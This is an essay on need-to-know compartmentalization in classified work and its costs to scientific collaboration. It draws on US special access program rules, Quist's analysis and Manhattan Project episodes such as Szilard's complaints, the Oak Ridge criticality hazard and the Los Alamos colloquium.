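# Need-to-know compartmentalization and its costs to scientific collaboration

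## Clearance, need-to-know and compartments: how they work

Under need-to-know compartmentalization, an organization divides its secret information into parts and opens each part only to the people whose work requires it, no matter how trustworthy others are. Governments have long used this method for weapons and intelligence, and some AI companies now use versions of it. It conflicts with research, because scientists make progress largely by sharing their findings and having others point out mistakes.

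A *clearance* is an official judgment that it is safe to trust a person with secrets up to a given level. To see a particular secret, a cleared person also needs *need-to-know*, a separate judgment that they require it for an assigned task. A colleague at a weapons laboratory can therefore refuse to give a Top Secret report to a physicist with a Top Secret clearance if the physicist's work doesn't require it. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) ties need-to-know to "specific classified information" and to a specific recipient, so approval for one document does not extend to another.

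A person with a clearance may still be told very little. One Harvard postdoc received his clearance after the FBI questioned his friends and neighbors, and went to Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, in the summer of 1957. He recalled in Inference that after a couple of days he and his office mate realized nobody was going to tell them anything, including what they were supposed to be doing, so they worked on their own physics problems. *Who Needs to Know*, in the London Review of Books, recounts a similar experience at the RAND Corporation, a research contractor, in 1958. A consultant with the highest clearance the Atomic Energy Commission offered mostly "didn't need to know anything", until a division leader brought him stacks of numbers to add.

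In both stories need-to-know was an everyday working rule. A *compartment*, a body of secret information open only to people admitted to it by name, makes that rule formal. *A Critique of the Codeword Compartment in the CIA* (CIA, 1977) makes the same distinction between "informal" compartmentation, where officers apply need-to-know as they go, and the "formal" kind, with codewords, access lists and indoctrination. Compartments can also contain subcompartments. In one family of satellite programs, general approval did not admit an officer to any of the subcompartments, and someone who needed access to all of them would have needed about six separate approvals.

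The United States has two main types of compartment. Sensitive compartmented information belongs to the intelligence services and mostly covers what they collect by technical means, such as intercepted signals and satellite photographs. A *special access program* is a government program with access limits and safeguards beyond those normal for its classification level. According to The War Zone's *Special Access Programs And The Pentagon's Ecosystem Of Secrecy*, at least three-quarters of the Pentagon's special access programs concern developing and buying technology.

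### Getting in and getting out

The Department of Defense publishes fairly detailed rules for admitting people to its classified programs. Candidates cannot nominate themselves. Someone already inside the program must nominate them and submit an access request explaining why they need the specific information. A scientist who has never heard of a program therefore cannot offer to help with it, and the people inside have to guess which outsiders would be useful.

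The candidate supplies a screening questionnaire no more than 365 days old and explains every "yes" answer. The candidate also needs a final clearance at the right level, a demonstrated need-to-know, and eligibility, which ordinarily includes enrollment in a system that keeps vetting people after they are cleared. If the candidate does not meet the clearance or vetting requirement, the nominator can write a "letter of compelling need" explaining the person's unique skills and why nobody else would be suitable.

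A personnel security official then checks the file and can recommend a closer look but cannot reject anyone. A program security officer examines the case and agrees or objects. If the questionnaire has revealed derogatory information, the program's manager also checks the need-to-know claim, and the security officer consults counterintelligence staff. An *access approval authority* makes the decision and can refuse because the candidate is ineligible, because there is no need-to-know, or because of a risk specific to the program, but must record the reason. The nominator may try again with a better argument. An earlier edition of the personnel rules, the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program (SAP) Security Manual* (2015), stated that approving access is "a separate and distinct action" from finding someone eligible. A person who already belongs to another program at the same level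 faces an easier eligibility check, but someone must still make a new case for their need-to-know.

After approval, the candidate signs an indoctrination agreement before learning what the secret is. Anyone who declines gets no access. The candidate then receives a briefing on what the program's critical information is and how to guard it. The candidate is now *read in*, meaning formally admitted to the compartment.

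Some programs also cap the number of people with access. A *billet* is one of a fixed number of places in a compartment, which the program assigns by organization and duty position, so someone with a good case for need-to-know may still have to wait for a vacancy. In 2015 the Department of Defense did not count security staff against the cap, but it now counts both them and the people who keep the program's computer systems secure. A reserve officer who also works on the program for a contractor takes up two billets. These rules leave fewer places for engineers unless the program requests a larger quota.

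Access is supposed to end with the task. A person posted elsewhere for more than 180 days must leave the compartment unless the need-to-know continues at the new post. The same rule applies to long medical or parental leave. At a debriefing, the departing person returns all program material, hears the penalties for disclosure again and signs an acknowledgment. The duty to keep the program's information secret does not expire. Security officers can also suspend access, and must do so immediately if the person refuses a polygraph examination. A suspended person gets written notice with a brief reason and can ask for reconsideration.

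### What the walls protect

Compartments control people whom the government has already judged trustworthy. That judgment is sometimes wrong, and even a loyal person can be careless or have a hacked computer. A compartment does little to prevent these failures, but it limits the loss, because an insider who is disloyal, careless or hacked exposes only what that insider can reach. For this reason, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.11* (2013), an instruction on managing special access programs, restricts access to the minimum number of people necessary to carry out the program.

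The need-to-know rule keeps out people who would have been useful but not strictly necessary, and in research it is hard to tell beforehand who is necessary and who is only useful.

### How secrecy slows science

Arvin Quist's *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* (2002), a chapter from his history of security classification, lists the harms of this secrecy. Quist wrote mainly for the people who decide what the US Department of Energy and its contractors keep secret, so he was not opposed to classification itself. He starts from the idea that each scientific advance depends on results that other people have already found and checked. Scientists who cannot see some of those results repeat work that has already been done, and lose time they could have spent on other work.

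They also lose ideas from other fields, which tend to come from unexpected places. Quist, for example, traces long-distance communication back to Galvani's experiments with frogs' legs. A need-to-know rule requires an official to say in advance who will find a result useful, and nobody can predict uses like this one. Quist also quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb. Even Groves told a Senate committee in 1946 that security rules probably kept some scientists from doing their best work, though he said security had to come first.

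In unclassified laboratories, according to research that Quist cites, a well-connected scientist known as a "technological gatekeeper" often picks up information outside and passes it on to nearby colleagues. In classified fields, information travels mostly in written secret reports, and researchers found no sign of a gatekeeper. Quist thinks this is probably because a scientist cannot fully discuss a problem with a gatekeeper in another group who has an equal clearance but no need-to-know.

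Secrecy also weakens peer review, because a secret report has few readers and perhaps none with the expertise to find its mistakes. Quist thinks the resulting errors may be among the most expensive consequences of classifying science. He also mentions that the British navy, working under heavy secrecy in 1912 and 1913, chose an inferior gun-control system for its warships and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland.

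Secrecy affects how hard scientists try, because they work partly for the respect of their peers, and few peers see a secret result. It also keeps some able people away. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear weapons work after the war, complained that it had trouble finding staff because many scientists expected that they would not be able to publish. A 1970 Defense Department report described growing difficulty in recruiting "the most brilliant and capable minds" for highly classified laboratories. Quist gives no total for these effects. He repeats an estimate that information security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project, and admits that nobody has measured the indirect costs well.

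Much of his evidence, however, concerns outward secrecy, which keeps information from people outside the organization, whereas compartments keep it from colleagues inside. The two often go together, but a laboratory can publish nothing and still let its whole staff talk about everything. Such a laboratory would have had the same trouble recruiting in 1949, since the complaint was about publication. Quist's most concrete claim about speed also concerns outward secrecy. He says the United States greatly extended its lead in microwave electronics and computing after a 1946 decision to release wartime research in those fields.

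Quist directly blames compartments for only two of the costs, and does so cautiously. He writes that need-to-know "may" account for the missing gatekeepers. On review inside the organization, he reports others' opinion that compartments make researchers more likely to follow dead ends. He also discusses the Manhattan Project, a difficult case for this argument because it had strict compartments and excellent results. He explains that the project had taken in most of the world's experts on the subject, so information still flowed among the people best able to use it. This explains how a project can succeed despite secrecy toward outsiders better than it explains success despite compartments, because having experts on the project helps only if they can talk to each other.

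### An illustration with 100 people

An invented laboratory gives a feel for the sizes involved. None of the figures below is a measurement.

A staff of 100 contains 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 possible pairs of colleagues. Dividing the staff into ten sealed groups of ten leaves 45 pairs in each group, or 450 in total, about 9% of the original. In exchange, each person has access to only a tenth of the secrets.

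Suppose one scientist makes an error, and each colleague who can see the work has an independent 2% chance of spotting it. The chance that at least one of *n* colleagues spots it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 86% for 99 colleagues and about 17% for nine.

The same formula applies to leaks. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking everything they can access. In the open laboratory, 100 people know any given secret, so the probability that it leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In the divided laboratory, ten people know it, and the probability is about 10%. In both laboratories, the chance that at least one staff member leaks something is about 63%.

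| | Open staff of 100 | Ten sealed groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs who can talk | 4,950 | 450 |
| Share of the secrets one person can reach | all | one tenth |
| Chance that colleagues catch a given error | 86% | 17% |
| Chance that a given secret leaks | 63% | 10% |

The people who might catch an error in a piece of work might also leak it. Whether compartments are worth having depends on how the harm from an error compares with the harm from a leak, and a laboratory racing to finish may decide differently from one whose rival is about to steal the result.

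Several of the assumptions make compartments look worse than they are. Nobody reads the work of 99 colleagues, and if 20 people in the open laboratory look at a given result, the laboratory's catch rate falls from 86% to about 33%. Colleagues' chances of spotting an error are also not independent, because an error that fools one expert tends to fool others with the same training. If half of all errors are invisible to everyone and each colleague has a 4% chance of spotting any of the rest, the average chance is still 2%, but the open laboratory catches 49% of errors and the divided one 15%. The nine people inside a group are also likely to know its work best, so their chance of spotting an error should be above average.

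Real groups are not fully sealed off from one another. An organization can use *sanitization*, removing the sensitive parts of a compartmented document so that people outside the compartment can read it. It can also appoint a *cross-compartment reviewer*, who is admitted to several compartments to compare and check the work in them. Either measure catches more errors than the illustration allows, but gives up some of the protection. The illustration also overstates the protection by assuming that secrets are split evenly. Directors, security officers and the administrators of shared computers often have access to many compartments, and a single hacked account belonging to one of them could expose far more than a tenth of the secrets.

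The illustration also understates the harm compartments do, because it leaves out errors that no one in a single group could find. The nine colleagues have no chance of catching an error that appears only when two groups compare their results, as when each group has designed its half of a device correctly but the halves do not fit together.

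## The Manhattan Project across its separate sites, 1940–1945

The Manhattan Project had to make the material for an atomic bomb and design the bomb at the same time, and did so at sites hundreds of miles apart. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the light form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated it from the heavier uranium. K-25 pumped uranium gas through barriers full of tiny holes, and Y-12 sorted the atoms with magnets. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, the other bomb material, from designs that began at a laboratory in Chicago. Los Alamos designed the weapons. Each site needed results from the others, but the Army restricted what staff at different sites could tell each other.

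Scientists complained during and after the war that these restrictions delayed the project. Most of the complaints are too general to check, but a few include dates and details. The physicist Leo Szilard said that compartmentalization kept scientists from realizing that a bomb could be made from light uranium (uranium-235). Richard Feynman described staff at Oak Ridge who did not know that the uranium they handled could start an accidental chain reaction. The Army also did not use a Navy method for enriching uranium until 1944.

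### Groves's rule

General Groves, who took charge in September 1942, wrote in his memoir that a man on the project should learn "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else." The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, quotes the passage. Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" and also thought it was good management, because it made people "stick to their knitting". He believed that the project existed to produce a weapon and that scientists could satisfy their curiosity elsewhere.

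Compartmentalization began before General Leslie Groves took charge of the project. In June 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, a new federal body for military research, took over the government's uranium work and required its subcommittees to follow strict compartmentalization. The Army later extended the policy from research to almost everything else. Army regulations required managers to organize employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. The Army also divided up plant blueprints so that one person could learn little about the whole, and told plant managers to split orders for raw materials among several suppliers to hide the materials' purpose. Nobody could travel from one site to another without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014).

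Scientists at different sites exchanged information under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves met Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, to settle what their laboratories could share. They agreed to exchange only data that would benefit the work at both places, which on its face ruled out sharing a result that would help only one. The agreement named the people who could take part and excluded information about production reactors, weapons and schedules. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person. Anyone who needed something the agreement did not cover had to ask Groves or his district engineer.

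Even people close to Groves had doubts about these rules. Richard Tolman, his scientific adviser, worried that they were not liberal enough, and Oppenheimer was soon troubled by the poor contact between Los Alamos and the other sites. In December 1942, Compton had already suggested that the project have more "responsible persons who are free of compartmentalization", who would now be called cross-compartment reviewers.

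Groves's statements about how compartmentalization affected scientists do not quite match. In his memoir he claimed that his rule "greatly improved overall efficiency". But in Senate testimony from February 1946, which Quist quotes in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, he granted that security could hold scientists back, since a scientist does a better job the more he knows about his own field and related ones. The two statements could both be true, since a rule can make individual physicists less effective and still speed up a project by keeping them on their assigned tasks. Groves gave no measurement of either effect. A manager can notice a physicist working on somebody else's problem, but cannot notice a solution that was never found because the rule kept the physicist away from that problem.

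### Szilard and the light bomb

Leo Szilard's *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, a memorandum dated 28 February 1944, is the most detailed wartime complaint about compartmentalization. Szilard had helped start the American program by drafting, with Albert Einstein, the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb. By 1944 he was at the Chicago laboratory and wanted to tell Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, what had gone wrong.

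Szilard and Groves detested each other, so neither is a neutral witness. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* recounts that Groves drafted a letter in October 1942 proposing to intern Szilard as an "enemy alien", and that he kept Szilard under surveillance throughout the war although the investigators found nothing. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves said Szilard wanted a committee of scientists to replace Bush and his deputy James Conant, and expected to dominate it.

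Szilard's main example comes from Columbia University in New York, where he and Enrico Fermi were studying the chain reaction while Harold Urey's group worked on separating uranium-235. To see that a uranium bomb was practical, someone had to combine nuclear physics, which could establish how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, with separation research, which could establish how much a factory could produce. The factory would be hopeless if a bomb needed tons, but feasible, though very expensive, if it needed a few pounds.

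According to Szilard, new rules prohibited free discussion between his group and Urey's from the autumn of 1940. His group had made the relevant nuclear measurements, but it had too little contact with Urey for anyone to realize that a bomb could be light. The British government told the Americans this in mid-1941. Szilard thought the British had succeeded because a handful of their physicists were free to discuss both groups' subjects. After the war he told a committee of Congress that "the two two's were in a different compartment", and that without this barrier "we could have had it eighteen months earlier".

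Other evidence supports Szilard's order of events. The National Counterintelligence Center dates the compartment rules to June 1940, a few months before he says he felt them and more than two years before Groves arrived. The British report came in July 1941, when a government committee known as MAUD concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make a bomb. Its findings helped persuade Bush to expand the American effort.

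Compartmentalization is a weaker explanation for why the Americans missed the idea that a bomb might need only a pound or so of material. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, made that estimate in March 1940. By Szilard's own account, the Columbia groups could still talk freely then, yet they had not seen it. The British were not especially open either. Frisch and Peierls were refugees from Nazi rule, and the committee that took up their idea initially excluded them from its discussions because of their origins.

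Szilard's own dates also do not easily account for the eighteen-month delay. The autumn of 1940 and the middle of 1941 are about nine months apart. Even if the barrier at Columbia caused that whole gap, the rest of the delay needs another explanation, and the memorandum contains several. Much of the memorandum concerns problems of money and authority, which free discussion would not have solved.

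| Szilard's complaint | Loss he claimed | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia's fission and separation groups could not talk freely from autumn 1940 | Americans missed the light bomb until mid-1941 | Compartments |
| Physicists outside Ernest Lawrence's project could not learn enough about the magnetic method to improve it | Inventions that nobody made | Compartments |
| The government gave too little support before 1942 | No figure | Money |
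| The Army hired the engineering firm Stone and Webster, which the scientists thought could not do the job | Four months | Authority |
| A committee moved an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee | Five months | Authority |

In the Stone and Webster case, the scientists had all the information they needed but lacked the power to act on it. Szilard wrote that they were practically unanimous in seeing the mistake and spoke of it freely in the laboratory, but that officials took four months to recognize it.

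The same goes for the argument over how to cool the Hanford reactors, which Groves also described. On an early visit to Chicago, he found five proposed methods and cut them to two in a morning, with helium strongly favored. "Then we went back to water," he told the interviewer. Groves remembered everyone agreeing to the cut. Szilard said the scientists wanted to keep developing the alternatives, and that Eugene Wigner, the physicist behind the water-cooled design, struggled to get even one engineer. The chemical company du Pont, which built Hanford, gave up on helium in February 1943 because of difficulties that Szilard said the Chicago scientists had written about long before. Both men therefore confirm that the project first favored the wrong method. But the knowledge that would have corrected this was in the laboratory Groves was visiting, so restrictions on sharing information between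 sites cannot be the main reason for the mistake.

Szilard's description of working with du Pont is closer to a problem of compartmentalization. He called it the "question-answer game". Du Pont might ask Chicago for a safe distance between two reactors. Knowing only the question, the scientists would make the most pessimistic assumptions and answer ten miles. Du Pont would then plan a site with 180 miles of roads and 160 miles of railroad. Szilard argued that if the scientists had been working on the whole problem, they would have suggested a compromise between safety and the waste of men, materials and time. Chicago received the blueprints, but its experts said they could not see the whole story from them. Experts who receive only a narrow question cannot tell whether it is the right one to ask. However, Szilard's remedy was to merge the two staffs, and relaxing the secrecy rules would not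 have changed du Pont's decision to decline offers of help from Fermi and Wigner.

His forecasts give some idea of his judgment. He gave K-25 no better than even odds of success, and thought the Hanford reactors had hardly more than an even chance of running for a reasonable period. Both worked. K-25 supplied partly enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Three Hanford reactors were running on 10 March 1945, when a Japanese balloon bomb struck a power line and briefly shut them down. These successes do not refute his forecasts, since two independent projects with even odds would both succeed one time in four.

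The first Hanford reactor nearly proved him right. It started in September 1944, more than three months behind the date in the memorandum, and soon lost power because a product of the chain reaction was absorbing neutrons. It recovered because engineers at du Pont, which Szilard had criticized for spending time and money on illusory safety, had built in about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists' design required.

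Szilard also predicted a rapid succession of inventions once the compartments came down. He called K-25 and Y-12 clumsy, and thought scientists with access to the basic facts would probably have found faster and cheaper ways to separate uranium, though he admitted he couldn't say what those were. He was right that a much better method existed. The Manhattan Project had worked on the gas centrifuge and dropped it, and Soviet engineers made it practical in the 1950s. The centrifuge uses a small fraction of the electricity that gaseous diffusion, the K-25 method, needs. It eventually replaced diffusion, although the United States kept a diffusion plant running until 2013. But compartments had not hidden the centrifuge from the project's leaders when they dropped it. Nobody can say whether a larger group of physicists with access to the facts would have made it work before the war ended.

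### The accidental chain reaction at Oak Ridge

The Oak Ridge hazard is a stronger case, since the danger does not depend on anyone's opinion of how the project was run. A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 metal has to weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but less than one kilogram can be enough when the uranium is dissolved in water. Hydrogen in the water slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones. The solution could release a burst of radiation that kills people nearby, though it would not explode like a bomb. Someone who knows only how much uranium a bomb needs will therefore think that a plant holding a few kilograms is safe.

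The National Counterintelligence Center reports that most workers across the project did not know exactly what their own facility was making. Officials invented a plausible but false explanation of the process and the product for workers at the magnetic separation plant.

In his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, Richard Feynman, who led a group of theorists at Los Alamos, recalled that Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong. Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going there to see why. The Army objected because it wanted to keep what Los Alamos knew in one place, but eventually let him go. At the plant, Segrè saw men wheeling along a container of green uranium solution. He asked whether they intended to handle the purified material in the same way, and they saw no reason not to. Army officers had known roughly how much uranium a bomb required and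 had reasoned that so much would never be in the plant, but they had not known that a much smaller amount could sustain a chain reaction in water.

Segrè then went through the plant noting where enriched uranium would collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely come together. One group worked on solutions and the other, Feynman's, on dry powder. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the Army resisted, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people there fully understood the danger. The officer in charge asked for a few minutes to think, then agreed. Feynman explained how neutrons behave, and the engineers redesigned the plant to keep dangerous quantities apart.

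Feynman was a famous storyteller describing events thirty years earlier, so the dialogue and the officer's quick decision may be embellished or misremembered. The official history independently confirms that the project deliberately misinformed people at the plant. An accident at Y-12 confirmed the danger in June 1958, when enriched uranium solution ran into a drum where workers expected only water, and the chain reaction exposed eight of them to serious radiation. By then, people at the plant had known about the hazard for more than a decade.

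No such accident happened during the war, but compartmentalization left the staff working in a danger they didn't know about, and the plant had to be redesigned. To remove the danger, the engineers needed only a few facts about slow neutrons and nothing about how the bomb worked. Under Groves's own rule, they should have had those facts from the start, because they could not do their job safely without them. They went without because the people who decided what Oak Ridge needed to know did not understand enough physics to judge, and the physicists who could have advised them were not allowed to see the plant.

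### The Navy's method

Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, separated uranium isotopes by liquid thermal diffusion. He put a liquid uranium compound in the narrow space between a hot pipe and a cold one. The lighter uranium drifted toward the hot wall and rose, so the liquid at the top contained slightly more uranium-235. The equipment was simple, but it needed enormous amounts of steam.

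When Roosevelt gave the bomb project to the Army in 1942, he told Bush to leave the Navy out. Groves visited Abelson's laboratory that September and was unimpressed by its pace. Scientific advisers reviewed the method and concluded that it would take far too long to produce uranium pure enough for a bomb. Contact between the Army and Navy efforts then lapsed, and in January 1944 the Navy began building its own 100-column plant at the Philadelphia Navy Yard.

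Oppenheimer heard about this work early in 1944 and saw that thermal diffusion could serve as a first stage, enriching uranium slightly before it went to the other Oak Ridge plants, which would produce more from the better feed. He wrote to Groves in April, and at the end of June Groves ordered a thermal diffusion plant for Oak Ridge, giving the contractor 90 days to build it. The plant, S-50, had 2,142 columns, each 48 feet tall. Some were running by September, but leaks caused trouble, and the whole plant was not working properly until the spring of 1945. It raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to a little under 0.9%, and the enriched uranium then went to K-25 and Y-12.

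Groves wrote in his memoir that if he had appreciated thermal diffusion he would have begun much sooner and built a bigger plant, and that the effect on uranium production in June and July 1945 would have been appreciable. He did not estimate how many days this would have saved, but a rough calculation is possible. The output of the magnetic plant rises approximately in line with the share of uranium-235 in its feed, so raising that share from 0.71% to 0.86% yields about 21% more. If the entire magnetic plant had received such feed for an additional six months, it would have produced six months' worth of uranium-235 in about five, saving one month. This assumes a large enough thermal plant and no change to K-25. Because the uranium bomb's design was ready before the uranium was, saving a month at Oak Ridge could have brought the weapon forward by several weeks.

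This loss is better supported than Szilard's because Groves, who made the rules, admitted it. But compartmentalization was only partly to blame. Groves and his advisers had known about thermal diffusion since 1942 and also knew what Oak Ridge was building. They treated the methods as competitors because they had asked only whether each could make bomb material alone. The separation from the Navy reduced the number of people who might have asked whether the methods could be combined. Abelson had little information about the Army's plants, and Oppenheimer did not study the Navy's results until 1944, when he saw the connection within weeks.

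### The case for Groves

Stanley Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, argued that histories of the project had paid too much attention to the scientists. In his account, Groves understood that their work was crucial but only one of "a host of critical components". This bears on compartmentalization because its loudest critics were scientists used to open university laboratories, while most of the tens of thousands of people the project eventually employed were building or operating plants. A pipefitter at Oak Ridge lost little by not knowing about plutonium research in Chicago, and a policy that seems absurd to physicists may have suited most of the organization.

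In his interview, Groves described an afternoon meeting in Chicago where fifteen or twenty leading scientists showed him on a blackboard how much material a bomb would need. When he asked how accurate the figure was, they said it was good to within a factor of ten. He said this was like asking a caterer to prepare for between ten and a thousand wedding guests. He had factories to order, and he wanted people to settle questions well enough for construction to start. By his account, the scientists had been working hard before he arrived, but without the urgency that came later.

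He told another story about the same meeting that supports the opposite conclusion. Following the equations on the blackboard, he noticed that ten to the minus six had become ten to the minus five. He suspected that the scientists were testing him, but someone had made a mistake, and correcting it changed the answer by a factor of ten. He was an Army engineer with no background in nuclear physics, and at least three Nobel laureates were in the room, but he caught the error because he could see the work.

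The best argument for Groves's management is that the project tested a bomb less than three years after he took over, having built several enormous plants for processes that nobody had operated at that scale. His management probably did not cripple the project. But its success does not show that compartmentalization helped, since there was no similar project without it for comparison. The project also had enough money to pursue several ways of producing bomb material at once, so it could survive mistakes that would have ruined a poorer one.

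Groves was willing to relax security when he could see that it slowed the project. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer despite the physicist's past Communist associations, because the project needed him. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," he wrote later. This suggests that compartmentalization survived because the loss of a conversation between two laboratories was less obvious than the loss of a laboratory director.

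Groves's defenders can also point to a clear success of wartime secrecy. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. German scientists measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, got the wrong answer, and gave up on graphite. American scientists measured it accurately, did not publish the result, and used graphite in their first reactors. Quist thinks German research would probably have gone much better with the correct figure. This is good evidence for keeping secrets from an enemy, but the Americans who withheld such results from journals were still sending them to other researchers in the field. Germany would have learned no more if all the physicists at Columbia had been free to discuss graphite with one another.

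It is harder to establish what compartmentalization within the project protected. By early 1944 its security officers had found no Axis espionage. Soviet agents obtained technical information from the laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago, and even more valuable material from Los Alamos. Compartmentalization presumably limited what each source at Berkeley or Chicago could hand over, but the official history does not estimate how much information this kept secret.

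Contemporary accounts give some idea of what the security restrictions cost the project in talent and time. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist from Westinghouse, decided after only a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful back at the company. He wrote that he found the security policy morbidly depressing and that it was like working "with three hands tied behind your back". James Franck, a Nobel laureate at Chicago, was more sympathetic to the Army. In September 1945 he said that its officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and had to be, but that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. A 1946 report on American wartime science, quoted by Quist, went further and held that secrecy had "merely slowed down our own production". Neither Franck nor the report estimated the length of the delay.

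The danger at Oak Ridge and Condon's departure are the losses most safely attributed to compartmentalization. The late start on thermal diffusion probably also lost the project weeks, but much of that delay came from poor judgment by people who already had the information. The barrier between the groups may have contributed to the missed insight at Columbia. Szilard's estimate of eighteen months remains conjecture, as does his belief that open discussion would have produced a better enrichment method during the war.

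## Los Alamos: open discussion inside a closed laboratory

Los Alamos was the main exception to Groves's rule that people should learn only what their own jobs required. Its scientists could discuss almost the whole problem of the bomb with each other. In return, they accepted guards, censored mail and very little contact with anyone outside. The laboratory went from introductory lectures in April 1943 to a successful test in July 1945, and it employed at least four Soviet spies. The evidence is mixed on whether open discussion was responsible for either the bomb's success or the spying.

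### The bargain between Groves and Oppenheimer

Before Los Alamos existed, groups at nine universities and institutes studied the physics of the bomb in a loose organization run from Chicago. By October 1942 the distance between groups was delaying even basic measurements, and the project's leaders decided to gather the work in one place. An argument about secrecy followed. According to the laboratory's official record, *Manhattan District History* by Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), many of the scientists Oppenheimer hoped to recruit had worked under the usual military restrictions in other war research and were "vigorously opposed to compartmentalization". They expected problems that nobody could list in advance.

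The two sides agreed to allow open discussion inside the laboratory and impose heavier restrictions outside it. This was one reason for putting the laboratory on a remote mesa in New Mexico. The site kept strangers out and kept the staff away from friends and colleagues to whom they might accidentally have revealed secrets.

Groves and James Conant, his scientific adviser, set out the division of authority in a letter dated 25 February 1943. *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943) made Oppenheimer, the civilian Scientific Director, responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families, though it did not promise free discussion. The Army's commanding officer on the site was responsible for housing, keeping out trespassers, and the guards, who enforced the precautions "deemed necessary by the Scientific Director". According to Hawkins and colleagues, this arrangement guaranteed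 that the military would not control what scientists told each other. An intelligence officer could advise Oppenheimer on security but did not set the policy.

David Hawkins, who wrote the volume on the war years, had helped to run the policy he was describing. Oppenheimer had put him in charge of security matters affecting the staff.

The arrangement restricted the staff's private lives. Until the autumn of 1944 they could not travel outside a small local area, or meet acquaintances from outside the project, except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency. After a rumor spread that somebody was secretly opening the mail, Oppenheimer complained to Groves, whose investigation found nothing. Many of the staff then asked for official censorship, which they would at least know about, and the Army introduced it in December 1943.

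Isolation also made the work harder. The staff needed reports on guns, explosives and armor from agencies that were not supposed to know Los Alamos existed, so they used blind addresses, a Denver telephone number and identification cards from another government body. Most of the officers who ran the town did not know what the laboratory was for, which hindered their cooperation with it.

The barrier between Los Alamos and the project's other sites did more damage. To plan its research, the laboratory had to know when the plants would deliver uranium and plutonium, but the estimates it received in the summer of 1943 were vague and contradictory. Its governing board concluded that scheduling was impossible and that unnecessary delays would certainly follow. The board wanted a full-time representative at Oak Ridge, but in November it got permission for Oppenheimer to visit. Los Alamos was still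 one compartment of a larger project, and open discussion among its scientists could not supply information held only at other sites.

### The weekly colloquium

Oppenheimer's best-known departure from Army practice was a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's work. Accounts differ on who could attend. Shapin's *Loose Talk* (2021) describes it as a forum for the leaders of the research divisions. But Hawkins and colleagues report that it was open to every staff member, meaning anyone with a scientific degree or equivalent training. Ben Diven, a physicist who was there, remembered it the same way and guessed that hundreds qualified. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History adds that staff members wore white badges, which showed that they could attend. Machinists, clerks and construction workers could not, so the laboratory still had a need-to-know rule, but one based on training instead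 of task.

In a typical session, a group leader explained what the group was doing and where it was stuck. Haskell Sheinberg, another veteran, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that speakers finished by listing their major problems and asking who could help. Diven said that someone with no connection to the group would often suggest an idea that turned out to be important.

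Groves objected to the colloquium because it could give one person a picture of the entire project. Hawkins agreed that anyone who attended regularly would have a generally complete and accurate view of the laboratory's problems and progress, but wrote that this was the purpose. Withholding essential scientific information would have defeated that purpose.

The dispute ended in a compromise during 1943. In May a committee Groves had appointed reviewed the laboratory and approved Oppenheimer's security policy. The colloquium continued and kept its audience, but as a concession to Groves's side, speakers avoided topics of great military value and little scientific interest, and sometimes left out the numbers when they could not avoid them. In early July Oppenheimer read out a letter at a colloquium from President Roosevelt thanking the scientists for their work.

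Hawkins and Diven disagree about what the meetings achieved. Diven called them one of the most important things at the laboratory because of the ideas they produced. Hawkins thought the colloquium was harder to justify on narrow technical grounds than the laboratory's other channels, since most technical information traveled through group meetings, seminars, written reports and ordinary conversation. He valued it mainly for giving people a sense of common effort and responsibility. If he was right, Groves and Oppenheimer fought hardest over the meeting that mattered least to the technical work, and the freedom to question colleagues informally was more useful.

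### Why Condon left

Edward Condon, the Westinghouse physicist who found the security policy depressing, came to Los Alamos in the spring of 1943 as Oppenheimer's second-in-command and resigned within about six weeks. His resignation letter is one of the best-known protests against the project's secrecy, but the compartmentalization he objected to was between Los Alamos and the project's other sites, not inside the laboratory. According to a biographical article, *Edward Condon*, the clash began when Groves rebuked Oppenheimer and Compton, his counterpart in Chicago, for discussing the work with each other. Condon was upset that Oppenheimer did not stand up for himself. Oppenheimer was in a poor position to do so, because the Army did not settle his clearance until July.

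His letter also objected to the censorship and isolation that the Army was then discussing, which were the conditions for open talk inside the laboratory. So he was rejecting part of that arrangement as well as the barrier between sites.

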